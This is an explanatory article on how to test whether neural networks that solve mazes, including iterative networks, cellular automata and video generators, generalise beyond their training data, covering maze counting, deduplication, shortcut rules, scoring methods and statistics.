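# Testing whether neural networks that solve mazes and visual puzzles generalise beyond their training data

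## What is a maze test, and what does "out of distribution" mean?

In a maze test, an experimenter trains a neural network on mazes with their solutions, then gives it other mazes and counts how many it solves. A neural network is a program that gets its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts a large set of numbers inside the network, called weights, until its outputs match the examples' answers.

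Nobody needs a neural network to solve mazes, because ordinary algorithms can find the shortest path through any maze. Ivanitskiy, Sandoval and colleagues argue in *maze-dataset* (2025), a paper on a software library for making mazes, that this makes mazes useful for studying how machine learning works. Since the experimenter always knows the right answer, they can turn to the harder question of whether the network's way of solving these mazes would also work on mazes of another kind.

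### The maze as a graph and as an image

To a computer scientist, a maze is a graph of cells on a square grid, with connections joining neighbouring cells that have no wall between them. The number of cells along one side is the lattice size, *g*.

An image has to show the walls as well, and walls take up room. The usual drawing gives each cell one square and puts a further square between each pair of neighbours, open for a passage and black for a wall. A maze of *g*×*g* cells then fills *n*×*n* squares, where *n* = 2*g* − 1, and *n* is the raster size. So 5×5 cells make a 9×9 image, as in this small maze, where # is wall, a dot is open floor, S is the start and G the goal:

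```
S # . . . . . . .
. # . # . # . # .
. # . # . # . # .
. # # # . # # # .
. . . . . # . . G
. # # # # # # # #
. # . # . . . # .
. # . # . # . # .
. . . . . # . . .
```

Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) call this format 9×9 in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*. Ivanitskiy and colleagues include the outer wall in their drawings, which makes the same maze 11 squares wide. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), a benchmark for language models, lists sizes 7, 11 and 15 for mazes that are 3, 5 and 7 cells wide. Because papers count differently, anyone comparing their results has to check which number is meant.

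The maze above is a perfect maze: it has no loops, and exactly one path joins any two cells. Its 25 cells have 24 connections, the fewest that can join them all. The path from S to G takes 10 moves and is the shortest because it is the only one. *Lost in Aggregation* uses only perfect mazes because every choice at a junction is then clearly right or wrong.

### The kinds of solver

The simplest solver is a fixed-depth network, which takes the maze as a colour image, passes it through a set number of layers and returns a black-and-white image with the path in white. Knutson and colleagues used one with 30 layers as a baseline. If each layer combines a square only with its immediate neighbours, then after 30 layers the answer at a square can depend only on squares up to 30 away, so it can't take into account the far end of a long corridor.

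Iterative networks avoid this problem by applying the same block of weights repeatedly. Step *k* computes the network's internal state *u*ₖ = *T*(*u*ₖ₋₁, *d*), where *d* is the maze image and *T* is the repeated block. A final layer turns the last state into a marked path. The experimenter can run more steps at test time than in training. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* (Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues, 2026) applies a strict version, the neural cellular automaton, to mazes. The network updates each square using only the 3×3 patch around it, so information moves at most one square per step.

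Video generators instead receive a picture of the maze as the first frame, usually with a written instruction, and return a video in which a ball or character moves. Tracking software then converts the movement into a path.

Reinforcement-learning agents learn by trial and error from rewards, and act one move at a time. Some never see the whole maze. For example, the simulated robot in *Beyond Specialization* (2026) receives only laser distance readings and a few other numbers.

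Large pretrained models, which include many of the newest video generators and the language models behind chatbots, learned from enormous general collections of text and images before anyone gave them a maze. A language model needs the maze as tokens, the units of text it reads and writes, and there are many ways to convert one. The library of Ivanitskiy and colleagues can list every connected pair of cells, then the start, the goal and the path as coordinates. The much smaller model in *SERA* (2026), trained specially on mazes, takes the squares of a 17×17 maze row by row and answers with a string of moves.

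### Three ways to score an answer

In a perfect maze there is little to argue about. Loops change that. Take the maze above and open the only # in its fifth row. This creates a loop of eight cells, and now two routes lead to the goal (asterisks mark the path):

```
valid, 10 moves          valid and optimal, 6 moves

S # . . * * * * *        S # . . . . . . .
* # . # * # . # *        * # . # . # . # .
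* # . # * # . # *        * # . # . # . # .
* # # # * # # # *        * # # # . # # # .
* * * * * . . . G        * * * * * * * * G
. # # # # # # # #        . # # # # # # # #
. # . # . . . # .        . # . # . . . # .
. # . # . # . # .        . # . # . # . # .
. . . . . # . . .        . . . . . # . . .
```

A valid path joins start and goal in one unbroken, unbranched line without crossing a wall, and both answers are valid. An optimal path is a valid path that is as short as possible, and only the right-hand answer is optimal. Exact match is stricter, because the answer must be identical to the reference answer stored with the maze. If the goal were in the top right corner instead, both ways round the loop would take 8 moves and both would be optimal, but only whichever one was stored as the reference would count as an exact match.

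The choice of scoring method changes the results considerably. As Etcheverry and colleagues point out, the 30×30 mazes in Maze-Hard, a popular benchmark, often have several shortest paths. However, the dataset stores only one for each maze. Spitznagel and Keuper (2026), in *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata*, scored the same Maze-Hard answers in two ways and found that 98.56% were valid but only 94.18% were optimal. They compared the second figure with 85.3% for an earlier iterative network. This comparison probably favours the new network, because the benchmark's standard score is exact match, which counts any shortest path other than the stored one as a mistake.

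The gap can be very large for video models. In *Reasoning via Video*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's video generator Sora-2 brought the ball to the goal in 75.0% of regular mazes and matched the reference path in 1.4%. Their "success rate" depends only on where the ball ends up, and they saw balls break through walls on the way. Neither figure gives the share of valid paths. In *Video Models Reason Early*, Newman, Zhu and Russakovsky (2026) call exact match "overly strict", partly because a small tracking error can make a correct video fail. They count a run as solved if the character reaches the goal without breaking the rules. This is close to a test of validity and seems the fairest choice for video.

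Some papers give partial credit instead. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) measures overlap, which is the area shared by the answer and the reference divided by the area covered by at least one of them. If area is counted in cells, the 10-move answer above would get 6/12, or 0.5, against the 6-move reference, even though it breaks no rule.

All of these scores need a correct reference or a check on the path, and both are quick to compute. Breadth-first search, the standard method, starts at S and spreads outwards one step at a time, labelling each cell with its number of steps from S. The label on G is the length of the shortest path, and following decreasing labels back from G to S gives the path itself. The search visits each cell at most once. Generating the mazes is also fast. Ivanitskiy and colleagues report that their basic generator,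 the algorithm that carves the passages, takes an average of 2.8 milliseconds for a maze of up to 10×10 cells.

### Stored answers, shortcuts and general methods

A network that solves every maze it trained on may have stored the answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation in language models as near-exact retrieval of something seen before, which typically fails if the wording changes more than slightly. A maze network that memorised would in effect look up each training image and return the path that came with it.

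Or it may have learned a shortcut, a rule that gives right answers on the training mazes for a reason that does not hold in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners, and the network learned the positions and ignored the shapes. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing when the positions changed. They also describe how rats, which see colour poorly, seemed to find their way through a maze by the colours of its walls but were actually using the smell of the paint.

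In a maze, the shortcut can be as simple as always heading for the bottom right corner, if the training goals were there. It can also be a proper algorithm such as dead-end filling, which closes off dead ends until only the path is left. This solves every perfect maze of any size but fails when there are loops.

The remaining possibility is a general method, such as breadth-first search, that works on any maze the task is supposed to include. People can disagree about which mazes those are. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that which solution counts as the intended one depends on who is judging, and someone who cared only about perfect mazes could reasonably call dead-end filling general. A claim that a network has learned a general method therefore means little unless it specifies which mazes the method covers.

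### In and out of distribution

The training distribution is the random process, including all its settings, that produced the training examples. For two of the iterative networks that Knutson and colleagues examined, this process carved a perfect maze of 5×5 cells by randomised depth-first search, then selected a start cell with exactly one open neighbour. Earlier researchers had run it 50,000 times to make the training set.

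An in-distribution test uses new mazes generated by the same process as the training mazes. This is the normal check in machine learning, and it can catch stored answers, because a network that only has a lookup table has no entry for a new maze. But it can also miss them. On a small lattice, the process generates the same mazes again (there are only 192 perfect mazes of 3×3 cells), and the network can solve a repeated maze from memory. A network can also memorise heavily and still cope with new examples of the same kind. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes language models that over-memorised their training data but kept up with normally trained ones on in-distribution tests. They fell behind on out-of-distribution tests, though only by 2.1 points on average.

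Shortcuts are harder to catch. Let ε be the share of mazes from the training distribution on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer. A test of *N* new mazes from that distribution then contains at least one such failure with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ. If ε is 0.001, a test of 1,000 mazes has a 63% chance of including a failure, and a single error in a thousand looks like noise. If ε is zero, as it is for dead-end filling on perfect mazes, the shortcut and the general method agree on every maze that the process can produce, so a bigger test of the same sort can't distinguish them.

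An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses mazes generated differently from the training mazes in a stated way. The property that changes is called the axis of shift. Knutson and colleagues used three axes. They enlarged the maze, let the start have more than one open neighbour, and opened extra walls at random to make loops. The two networks had perfect scores on mazes like those they trained on, but both lost accuracy when the only change was to let the start have more than one open neighbour.

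Mazes also let researchers control how the test data differ from the training data. Photographs of cows on a beach differ from photographs of cows in a field in many ways at once, whereas a maze generator has separate settings for size, loops, the start position and other properties. These settings are not fully independent. Larger mazes tend to have longer paths, so Newman and colleagues placed the goal at random in some of their mazes to separate size from path length. Ivanitskiy and colleagues warn that a maze with many loops may have no dead end to start from.

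A shift can make the mazes harder or merely different. In *Bridging Reasoning to Learning*, Samiei (2025) reserves the term "complexity out-of-distribution" for test items whose simplest solution is more complex than that of any training example, for instance because it takes more steps. A much larger maze with a longer path fits this definition. New wall colours don't, and a start cell with two exits doesn't obviously fit it either.

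Not every shift exposes every shortcut. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, ranked question-answering models by their scores on several datasets, and again by how little they relied on known shortcuts. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.70 for the in-distribution test but only 0.09 for one widely used OOD dataset, which makes that dataset nearly useless for detecting reliance on shortcuts. This was partly because the training and test datasets contained the same shortcuts. The same problem can arise with mazes. A test that changes only the size of perfect mazes will never catch a model that relies on dead-end filling, because larger perfect mazes have no loops either. The shift has to break whatever the shortcut depends on, so the experimenter needs some idea of what the shortcut might be.

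"Out of distribution" is harder to define for large pretrained models, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. Hochlehnert and colleagues make no assumptions about which tasks their video generators had been trained on, and they invented some new tasks to rule out familiarity, but these did not include mazes. When such a model solves an unusual maze, "out of distribution" can only mean that the maze is unlike those the experimenter knows the model was trained on.

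## How do you build a held-out test that memorising cannot pass?

A held-out test is a set of mazes excluded from training. It can rule out memorisation only if the same mazes don't also appear in the training data, which depends on how many different mazes there are. Ruling out shortcuts is harder, because a shortcut can also solve mazes that weren't in the training data.

### Count the possible mazes

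A perfect maze is a spanning tree, which is a set of connections that joins all the cells without forming a loop. Gustav Kirchhoff's matrix-tree theorem, explained in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *The Matrix-Tree Theorem*, gives the number of spanning trees of any finite graph.

To use the theorem, make a table with one row and one column for each cell. On the diagonal, write how many neighbours the cell has on the lattice. Everywhere else, write −1 if the two cells are neighbours and 0 if they aren't. Then delete one row and the matching column, and take the determinant of what remains. For a 2×2 lattice, where every cell has two neighbours, this leaves

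```
 2  -1   0
-1   2  -1
 0  -1   2
```

and the determinant is 2 × (4 − 1) − 2 = 4. This is easy to confirm by hand, since the four possible connections form a ring and leaving out any one of them gives a perfect maze.

Counting the mazes on larger lattices takes a computer. The second column below comes from *Number of spanning trees in n X n grid*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences. The third comes from another OEIS entry, *A349718* (Koss, 2021), which counts rotated and mirrored versions of a maze as one. A maze task also needs a start and a goal, and a 3×3 lattice has 9 × 8 = 72 ways to place them.

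| Lattice size | Perfect mazes | Ignoring rotations and reflections | Tasks with start and goal | Tasks divided by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 192 | 28 | 13,824 | about 1,700 |
| 4×4 | 100,352 | 12,600 | 24,084,480 | about 3 million |
| 5×5 | 557,568,000 | 69,699,849 | about 335 billion | about 42 billion |

The last column divides by eight because a square has eight rotations and reflections. The result is approximate because some mazes look the same after a rotation or reflection. For example, there are 28 different 3×3 layouts, not 192/8 = 24.

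Suppose someone trained a network on 50,000 tasks drawn uniformly at random from the 13,824 possible on the 3×3 lattice. The training set would miss about e^(−50,000/13,824), or 2.7%, of all tasks, so about 97% of the "new" test examples would be exact repeats. If rotated and mirrored copies count as repeats, practically all of them would be. On a 5×5 lattice, the chance that a new task repeats one of 50,000 training tasks, even rotated or mirrored, is about one in a million. Real generators don't draw uniformly (depth-first search favours long corridors), so repeats are more common than these estimates, but the gap between the two lattices is enormous.

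Some published tests use mazes too small to rule out memorising. Deng (2025), in *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation*, tested six video generators on 3×3 mazes made with Kruskal's algorithm, 15 mazes per model, and Sora-2 solved 87% of them. Nothing in this result suggests that Sora-2 had memorised the mazes, but if start and goal are in opposite corners, there are only 12 possible routes between them. Some of the test mazes are probably also repeats. If every layout were equally likely, 15 mazes would include, on average, about four pairs with the same layout after rotation or reflection.

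### Remove duplicates, including mirrored ones

A test set can contain training mazes even when billions of mazes are possible. The easiest way to cause this is to generate both sets with the same random seed, the number that fixes all of the generator's random choices. Ivanitskiy, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *A Configurable Library for Generating and Manipulating Maze Datasets*, report that exact duplicates hardly ever occur in practice. This is plausible for larger lattices but, by the count above, it can't be true of 3×3. Their library has one filter that removes exact copies and another that removes near-copies, which it identifies by the number of positions at which two mazes differ.

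A rotated copy usually differs from the original at many positions, so it would get past both filters. You can catch it by writing out each maze in all eight orientations as a string of characters, with start and goal marked, and keeping whichever string comes first alphabetically. Two mazes are copies if they end up with the same string. If the answer is an undirected path, swapping start and goal doesn't change it, so there are sixteen strings to compare for each maze.

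How much this matters depends on the network. Etcheverry and colleagues trained their network on rotated and mirrored versions of their small training mazes as well as the originals, so it had already seen those versions. Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Recursive Message Passing*, built a network that treats all eight orientations identically, and they also randomly swapped the two ends of the path during training. They generated 100 extra mazes for choosing between versions of the network and checked that none matched any of the 2,000 mazes already in the dataset. An accidental match is practically impossible at 30×30 squares, walls included, but the check would catch a reused random seed.

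Test mazes that nearly copy training mazes are a subtler problem, since moving a wall in a far corner often leaves the correct path unchanged. The most direct safeguard is to write a short program that finds the most similar training maze with the same start and goal and returns its stored path. Its score on the test set is the baseline for simple lookup, and a network has to do clearly better.

### Change one property at a time, then combine them

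Once memorisation has been ruled out, the next step is to make test sets that each differ from the training distribution in one stated way. *Reasoning via Video* tested a video generator separately on changes of difficulty, maze type and texture. Combining shifts is also worthwhile, because a network may handle large mazes and mazes with loops but fail on large mazes with loops. Knutson and colleagues tested their three shifts separately, then trained new networks and tested them on 1,000 mazes for each combination of size and loops.

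Changing only one property of a maze is difficult because many properties change together. Newman and colleagues used open grids in which an elf has to reach a gift without stepping on frozen lakes. On 8×8 grids, their best method for producing a single video solved 7.5% of mazes when the gift was in the far corner and 62.2% when it was in a random place. The paths to the far corner were longer. Success on these grids had a correlation of −0.81 with path length and almost none with the density of lakes. Someone who tested only far-corner goals might have concluded that the model couldn't handle 8×8 grids.

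Loops raise a similar problem. A perfect maze of *g*×*g* cells has (*g* − 1)² walls left to open, so if each one opens with probability *p*, the maze gets *p*(*g* − 1)² extra connections on average. With *p* = 0.1, this average is 1.6 for a 5×5 lattice and 57.6 for a 25×25 lattice, so enlarging the maze while keeping *p* fixed multiplies it by 36. About 19% (0.9¹⁶) of the 5×5 mazes in the "loops" test set have no loops. It is best to report the actual number of extra connections alongside *p*, and to drop the mazes that have none.

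You can hold the other properties constant in two ways. One is to generate far more mazes than you need, sort them into groups by path length and number of junctions, and take equal numbers from each group for every test condition. Ivanitskiy and colleagues' library can filter by path length and accepts custom filters for other properties. The other way is to make matched pairs by copying a perfect maze and opening one wall in the copy. An extra passage can shorten the shortest path but never lengthen it, so looped mazes tend to be easier in this respect. You can avoid this by opening a wall that leaves the shortest path unchanged. Any difference in success within the pairs then comes from the loop or the junctions it creates.

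Some shifts change several properties that are hard to separate. Spitznagel and Keuper kept the mazes at 30×30 squares and changed only the generator, but they note that this also changed the wall density and corridor shape. Passing such a test is still informative, but if a network fails, further tests would be needed to find out which of these changes caused the failure.

### List the rules that a network might have learned

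To choose shifts that break likely shortcuts, write down the rules that would do well on the training mazes, program each of them, and look for mazes on which they give different answers. Four obvious candidates are:

- heading for the goal, which means moving to a neighbouring cell only if it is closer to the goal, ignoring walls when measuring distance;
- following the left-hand wall;
- filling dead ends;
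- breadth-first search.

Here is a maze of 5×5 cells that separates all four:

```
. . . . . . . . .
. # . # . # . # .
. # . # . # . # .
# # . # # # # # .
S . . . . . . # G
# # . # # # # # .
. # . . . . . . .
. # # # . # . # #
. . . . . # . . .
```

The only way out of S is to the right, and the next cell is a junction with three ways on. The path straight ahead is a dead end that stops next to the goal. The other two form a loop of 12 cells, and the goal is on it.

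| Rule | Answer on this maze | Valid? | Optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head for the goal | Goes straight ahead and stops after 3 moves, with a wall between it and G | No | No |
| Follow the left-hand wall | Takes the upper route, 8 moves after erasing a detour into a dead end | Yes | No |
| Fill dead ends | Marks S and the entire loop, 13 cells in all | No | No |
| Breadth-first search | Takes the lower route, 6 moves | Yes | Yes |

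If you close any one passage on the loop, the maze becomes perfect and the last three rules mark the same path (again ignoring detours). Only the rule of heading for the goal still fails. The start, S, has only one open neighbour, as in the training mazes for Knutson and colleagues' networks. If it had two, a failure might be due to the start rather than the loop.

Random mazes that separate the rules may be rare, but finding them takes little compute. A program can generate mazes in bulk, run all the rules on each and keep those on which the answers differ. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) describes a filter of this kind for 8×8 mazes without loops. All of its strategies find the same path in such mazes, so the filter compares the steps they take to find it. It keeps a maze only if breadth-first search, depth-first search, dead-end filling and two other strategies each produce a different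 sequence of steps, and if depth-first search has to backtrack at least once. This comparison only works if the network writes out its steps, as the paper's model does.

Dead-end filling, one of the rules in this list, can do very well on an existing benchmark. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) describes a solver for Maze-Unique, a set of 30×30-square mazes with only one correct path. The solver starts with every open square marked as path and unmarks one dead-end square per move, which is in effect dead-end filling. With suitable settings, it solved at least 99 of 100 held-out mazes in every run, even when trained on as few as 10 mazes. A high score on Maze-Unique therefore doesn't show that a network has learned anything beyond dead-end filling.

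Newman and colleagues built small sets of mazes to detect when a model heads straight for the goal instead of finding a path. In their "decoy" mazes, the gift that the elf must reach is very close, but a lake lies between them, and the correct detour takes 4 or 5 moves. Only 6% of the videos succeeded, and in the most common failure the elf walked into the lake. In mazes that were more than 75% lake but had a single corridor of 3 to 7 moves, 69% succeeded. The paths were of similar length, so the model seems able to follow a short path unless there is a misleading direct line to the goal. However, there were only four decoy mazes, and the result would be more convincing with a few hundred.

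### Choose a score that accepts every correct answer

Exact match works for perfect mazes but becomes unreliable once there are loops, because the number of shortest paths can grow quickly. Fourteen choices between two equally short routes give 2¹⁴ = 16,384 shortest paths, and according to Salvatori and colleagues, a maze in the Maze-Hard benchmark can have between ten thousand and ten billion. The stored answer is whichever one the A* search algorithm returned, which depends on details such as the order in which the program checks neighbouring squares. To score well, a network has to learn how that particular program breaks ties. A network that picked a shortest path at random would be right every time but score close to zero.

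Etcheverry and colleagues trained the same kind of network on Maze-Hard twice. It scored 86.6% when the reference paths came from A* and 94.7% when they came from breadth-first search. The choice of reference may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers added rotated and mirrored mazes to the training data only when using breadth-first search. They couldn't do this with A* because it may choose a different route when a maze is rotated.

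One solution is to check directly whether the path is valid and as short as possible. Another is to keep only mazes with a single shortest path, which breadth-first search can identify by counting shortest paths. S gets a count of 1, and every other cell gets the sum of the counts of its open neighbours that are one step closer to S. The count at G is the number of shortest paths. The maze above has a count of 1 despite its loop, so exact match is a fair test of optimality there, and dead-end filling still fails it. Mazes that have loops but only one shortest path are therefore a better choice than perfect mazes.

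Partial credit can make a network look much better than it is. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) gives two scores for each network: the share of correct moves, and the share of mazes in which all 100 moves are correct. If errors were independent, a network with 99% of its moves right would get only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the mazes right. Its whole-maze score would also fall on longer paths, even if its accuracy per move stayed the same. Judging only the end of an answer can also miss errors. Deng's automatic judge compared the last frame of each video with the expected last frame. Its scores agreed closely with those of human raters, but a dot that cuts through a wall can still produce a perfect last frame.

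### Fix the computation and choose the model in advance

Many maze solvers do better with more test-time computation, so experimenters should state the computation budget for each result. The budget can grow with the size of the maze, as long as they set the formula beforehand rather than trying several and reporting the best. The unit used to measure the budget also matters. On mazes of 201×201 squares, Etcheverry and colleagues ran their network for 13,000 steps and compared it with an older one that ran for 2,000 steps but used about 44 times as much arithmetic in total.

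Allowing repeated attempts can also raise a model's score. A model that solves a maze in 20% of its attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten. For one video generator on 4×4 grids, Newman and colleagues raised the success rate from 61.8% to 86.8% by allowing ten full videos per maze instead of three. Something then has to pick the best attempt, and in their main method the program that does this has access to the positions of the goal and the lakes. Salvatori and colleagues report separately how often selecting by the network's own confidence gives a correct answer and, as an upper limit, how often at least one attempt is correct.

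Training also produces many versions of a network, and choosing the one with the best score on the shifted test set spoils the test. If 20 versions would each solve 90% of such mazes in the long run, the luckiest will solve about 95 on average in a test of 100. The problem is worse if the versions differ in ability, as they often will. Training data usually leave several solutions equally good (underspecification), so two versions with the same in-distribution score can behave very differently after a shift. Picking the one that suits the test mazes uses information that the network was not supposed to have.

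It is safer to choose between versions of a network using new mazes from the training distribution, as Salvatori and colleagues did with their 100 extra mazes. *Continuous Memory Machines* avoids the choice by using each network's final scores. If all the versions score close to 100% in distribution, a compromise is to choose on one kind of shift and test on another. For example, the choice could use slightly larger mazes and the test could use mazes with loops, though the result would no longer count as a test of size. Once a test set is public, other researchers will gradually tune their networks to it too, so it helps to generate a new one for each study or to keep one private, as the makers of the ARC puzzles do.

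### Work out what the numbers can support

A network that solves all 100 test mazes could still fail on about 3% of mazes of that kind. If its failure rate is *f*, it will solve *N* mazes in a row with probability (1 − *f*)ᴺ. For *N* = 100, this probability drops to 5% when *f* is 2.95%, which is therefore the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. For other test sizes, the limit is roughly 3/*N*, so claiming a failure rate below one in a thousand requires about 3,000 mazes without a failure.

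For other scores, the Wilson interval is a good standard choice. With a success rate *s* in *N* mazes and *z* = 1.96, the 95% interval is

```
s + z²/2N  ±  z √( s(1 − s)/N + z²/4N² )
----------------------------------------
               1 + z²/N
```

For 94 successes in 100, this gives an interval of 87.5% to 97.2%. In Deng's test, Sora-2 solved 13 of 15 mazes (87%), which gives an interval of 62% to 96%.

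You can compare two networks by testing them on the same mazes and looking only at the mazes that one solved and the other didn't. Suppose one network solves 94 mazes and the other solves 90, and that only the first solved five of them and only the second solved one. Six coin tosses would split 5–1 or more unevenly 22% of the time, so the difference could easily be luck.

These formulas treat every maze as an independent trial, so videos of the same maze should not be counted separately. A success rate over many videos of four decoy mazes has a sample size of four. The formulas also describe a single trained network. Another training run with a different random seed may give different results, especially on shifted mazes, so a claim about a training method needs several runs. *Continuous Memory Machines* gives the average and spread over three runs, which is better than one but still few.

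### Find out why the network failed

A network that can find paths may still fail on a shifted maze for other reasons, such as how it represents positions. The text format in Ivanitskiy and colleagues' library can give each cell its own token. A model trained only on 5×5 mazes in this format has never received the token for a cell in the sixth row, so it can't be expected to solve a 6×6 maze. Placing small training mazes at random positions on a larger grid would at least include all the tokens in training.

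Image resolution can have a similar effect. The networks in *Continuous Memory Machines* receive a maze of 39×39 squares as 10×10 patches, so each patch covers about 4×4 squares. If a larger maze is fitted into the same image, each patch contains more walls, and some may become impossible to make out. The number of pixels per square should therefore stay constant when the test mazes differ in size from the training mazes. A simple control is to give the network a task that needs the same visual detail but no search, such as marking all the walls.

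A video generator may fail a maze because its clip is too short. On paths of 10 to 13 moves, the model that Newman and colleagues studied solved 7% of mazes with ordinary sampling. The rate rose to 67% when they let it continue from the last good frame, selected promising attempts early and allowed more computation, so most of the original failures were evidently not due to an inability to find the way. The decoy failures seem closer to a shortcut than to the limits of perception that Newman and colleagues describe. The same model avoided the lakes in most of its videos of much denser mazes, so in the decoy failures it seems to detect the lake and cross it anyway.

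Even if a network passes, it may have learned a rule that nobody thought of, because mazes on which the candidate rules disagree can only eliminate rules on the list. Passing on one axis, such as maze size, is also no evidence about others, such as whether the maze has loops. Given enough steps, one of Knutson and colleagues' networks solved every larger perfect (loop-free) maze they tested in which the start had only one open neighbour. On mazes with loops, it made almost exactly the mistakes that dead-end filling makes.

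## Does solving larger mazes show that a network has learned a general method?

A network trained only on small mazes can't have stored the answers to large ones, so success on large mazes looks like good evidence of a general method. Early studies of iterative maze networks relied on this test, changing only the size of the mazes.

### From 9×9 to 99×99

In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues trained networks on 50,000 mazes with a raster size of 9×9 (5×5 cells) and tested them on 10,000 mazes of 13×13 (7×7 cells). They compared iterative networks with fixed-depth networks that had the same number of layers but didn't reuse their weights. At 44 layers, the iterative networks solved 30% of the larger mazes and the fixed-depth ones 23%. Iterative networks trained with 20 steps (84 layers) solved about half. Running these networks for five more steps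 than in training raised the rate above 70%.

Extra steps let information travel farther across the maze, but this probably doesn't fully explain why they help. Schwarzschild and colleagues also used a simpler task, in which a network reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. They built fixed-depth networks in which information could travel as far as in an iterative network running for 16 steps, but the fixed-depth networks still did far worse on strings longer than those in training.

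A network that runs for longer can also reach the right answer and then lose it, a problem known as overthinking. DT-Net, by Bansal and colleagues, and PI-Net, by Anil and colleagues, were both attempts in 2022 to make long runs reliable. Knutson and colleagues later retested these two networks, which have about 780,000 weights each.

Both networks use the update described earlier, *u*ⱼ = *T*(*u*ⱼ₋₁, *d*), which takes the maze image *d* as input at every step. If the image entered only at the start, each network would have to keep a copy of all the walls in its internal state through thousands of steps, and any damage to the copy would be permanent.

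Bansal and colleagues trained DT-Net progressively. They ran it for a random number of steps, kept the state it had reached, and ran it from there for another random number of steps. They then adjusted the weights to bring the output closer to the solution, taking only the second run into account. The network therefore has to learn a step that improves whatever state it starts from, because it can't rely on starting from a blank state or finishing at a particular step.

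PI-Net's answer comes from a fixed point, a state *u*\* that the update leaves unchanged (*u*\* = *T*(*u*\*, *d*)). A numerical solver searches for this state. Anil and colleagues wanted the network to be path-independent, meaning that it reaches the same final state from any starting state. To encourage this, they started half of the training examples from a random state and half from zeros, and they varied how long the solver ran. Path independence only makes sense if the maze is fed in at every step. If the maze entered only through the starting state, a path-independent network would give the same answer to every maze.

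For the retest, Knutson and colleagues generated 100 perfect mazes at each of ten raster sizes from 9×9 to 99×99. The largest have 50×50 cells, 100 times as many as the training mazes. With 3,000 steps, DT-Net solved all the mazes. This is remarkable extrapolation, although 100 mazes per size are too few to rule out rare failures.

PI-Net was nearly perfect on the smaller mazes but declined above 59×59. Its accuracy was the same after 1,000 steps as after 3,000, so running it for longer wouldn't have helped. Some of the decline may be due to the solver rather than to what the network learned. A setting in the solver limits how many earlier states it can use to estimate the fixed point. The original code seems to have set this limit at 40, and with that value PI-Net failed on every 49×49 maze. When Knutson and colleagues raised it to 1,000, the same weights did well at that size. Failure on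 large mazes therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned the wrong rule.

### The internal state doesn't have to settle

Bansal and colleagues suggested that DT-Net can solve larger mazes because its internal state converges to a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues checked this by measuring the distance between consecutive states, ‖*u*ⱼ₊₁ − *u*ⱼ‖, from step 3,001 to step 3,400. The distance would be practically zero if the state had converged. For DT-Net, it often levelled off well above zero because the state was alternating between two points.

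To find out how common this was, they used topological data analysis, which describes the shape of a set of points by counting its separate clusters and its loops. A single cluster without loops means that the state has settled, and two clusters without loops mean that it alternates between two points. The table shows what DT-Net did on 100 mazes of each size:

| Raster size | Settled | Alternated between two points | Other patterns |
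|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 15 | 79 | 6 |
| 19×19 | 0 | 88 | 12 |
| 39×39 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 59×59 | 0 | 98 | 2 |

The other patterns include states that alternate between two loops. PI-Net's state settled for every maze tested, but the network still got some of the 69×69 mazes wrong. Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between how a network's state behaved and whether its answer was correct.

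The state can keep changing without affecting the answer because the final layer reduces the state to one black or white value per square, and many states give the same picture. For example, if one number in the state flips between +1 and −1 at every step but the final layer doesn't use that number, the marked path stays the same.

Programs often stop an iterative network once consecutive states are nearly identical, but DT-Net would rarely meet that condition, so it would be better to monitor the marked path. The result also means that whether a network's state settles is not evidence for or against it having found a sound method.

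### Longer paths defeat video generators more than larger grids do

Larger mazes usually have longer paths. To separate size from path length, an experimenter can put the start and goal close together in a large maze, or choose unusually long paths in a small one, but the separation still isn't perfect. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) tests models trained on 4×4 grids on 5×5 grids with the start and goal on opposite edges. These paths are no longer than the training paths, but they need four moves in a row in the same direction, which is impossible on a 4×4 grid.

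Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Frames*, separated the two for a video generator. They fine-tuned Wan 2.2, an open model with 5 billion weights, on 4,000 mazes of 3×3 to 6×6 cells whose paths had at most 12 moves. The moving character was one of 40 icons. They then tested the model on larger grids with paths of up to 12 moves, on familiar grids with paths of 13 to 18 moves, and on both changes together. Every test also had a version with icons that the model hadn't met in training. For comparison, they fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that looks at the maze and answers in text. The figures are percentages of exact matches:

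| Test mazes | Video model, familiar icons | Video model, new icons | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 to 6×6, up to 12 moves | 96.0 | 95.5 | 58.3 |
| 7×7, up to 12 moves | 90 | 92 | 20.0 |
| 8×8, up to 12 moves | 80 | 78 | 19.2 |
| 5×5, 13–18 moves | 44 | 36 | 0 |
| 6×6, 13–18 moves | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 7×7, 13–18 moves | 40 | 38 | 0 |
| 8×8, 13–18 moves | 32 | 32 | 0 |

The video model's score fell by 16 points when the grid had two extra rows and columns, but by over 50 when the paths were longer, even on grids of a familiar size. With long paths, enlarging the grid from 5×5 to 8×8 made fairly little further difference. A test that only used larger mazes would not have separated the effects of grid size and path length.

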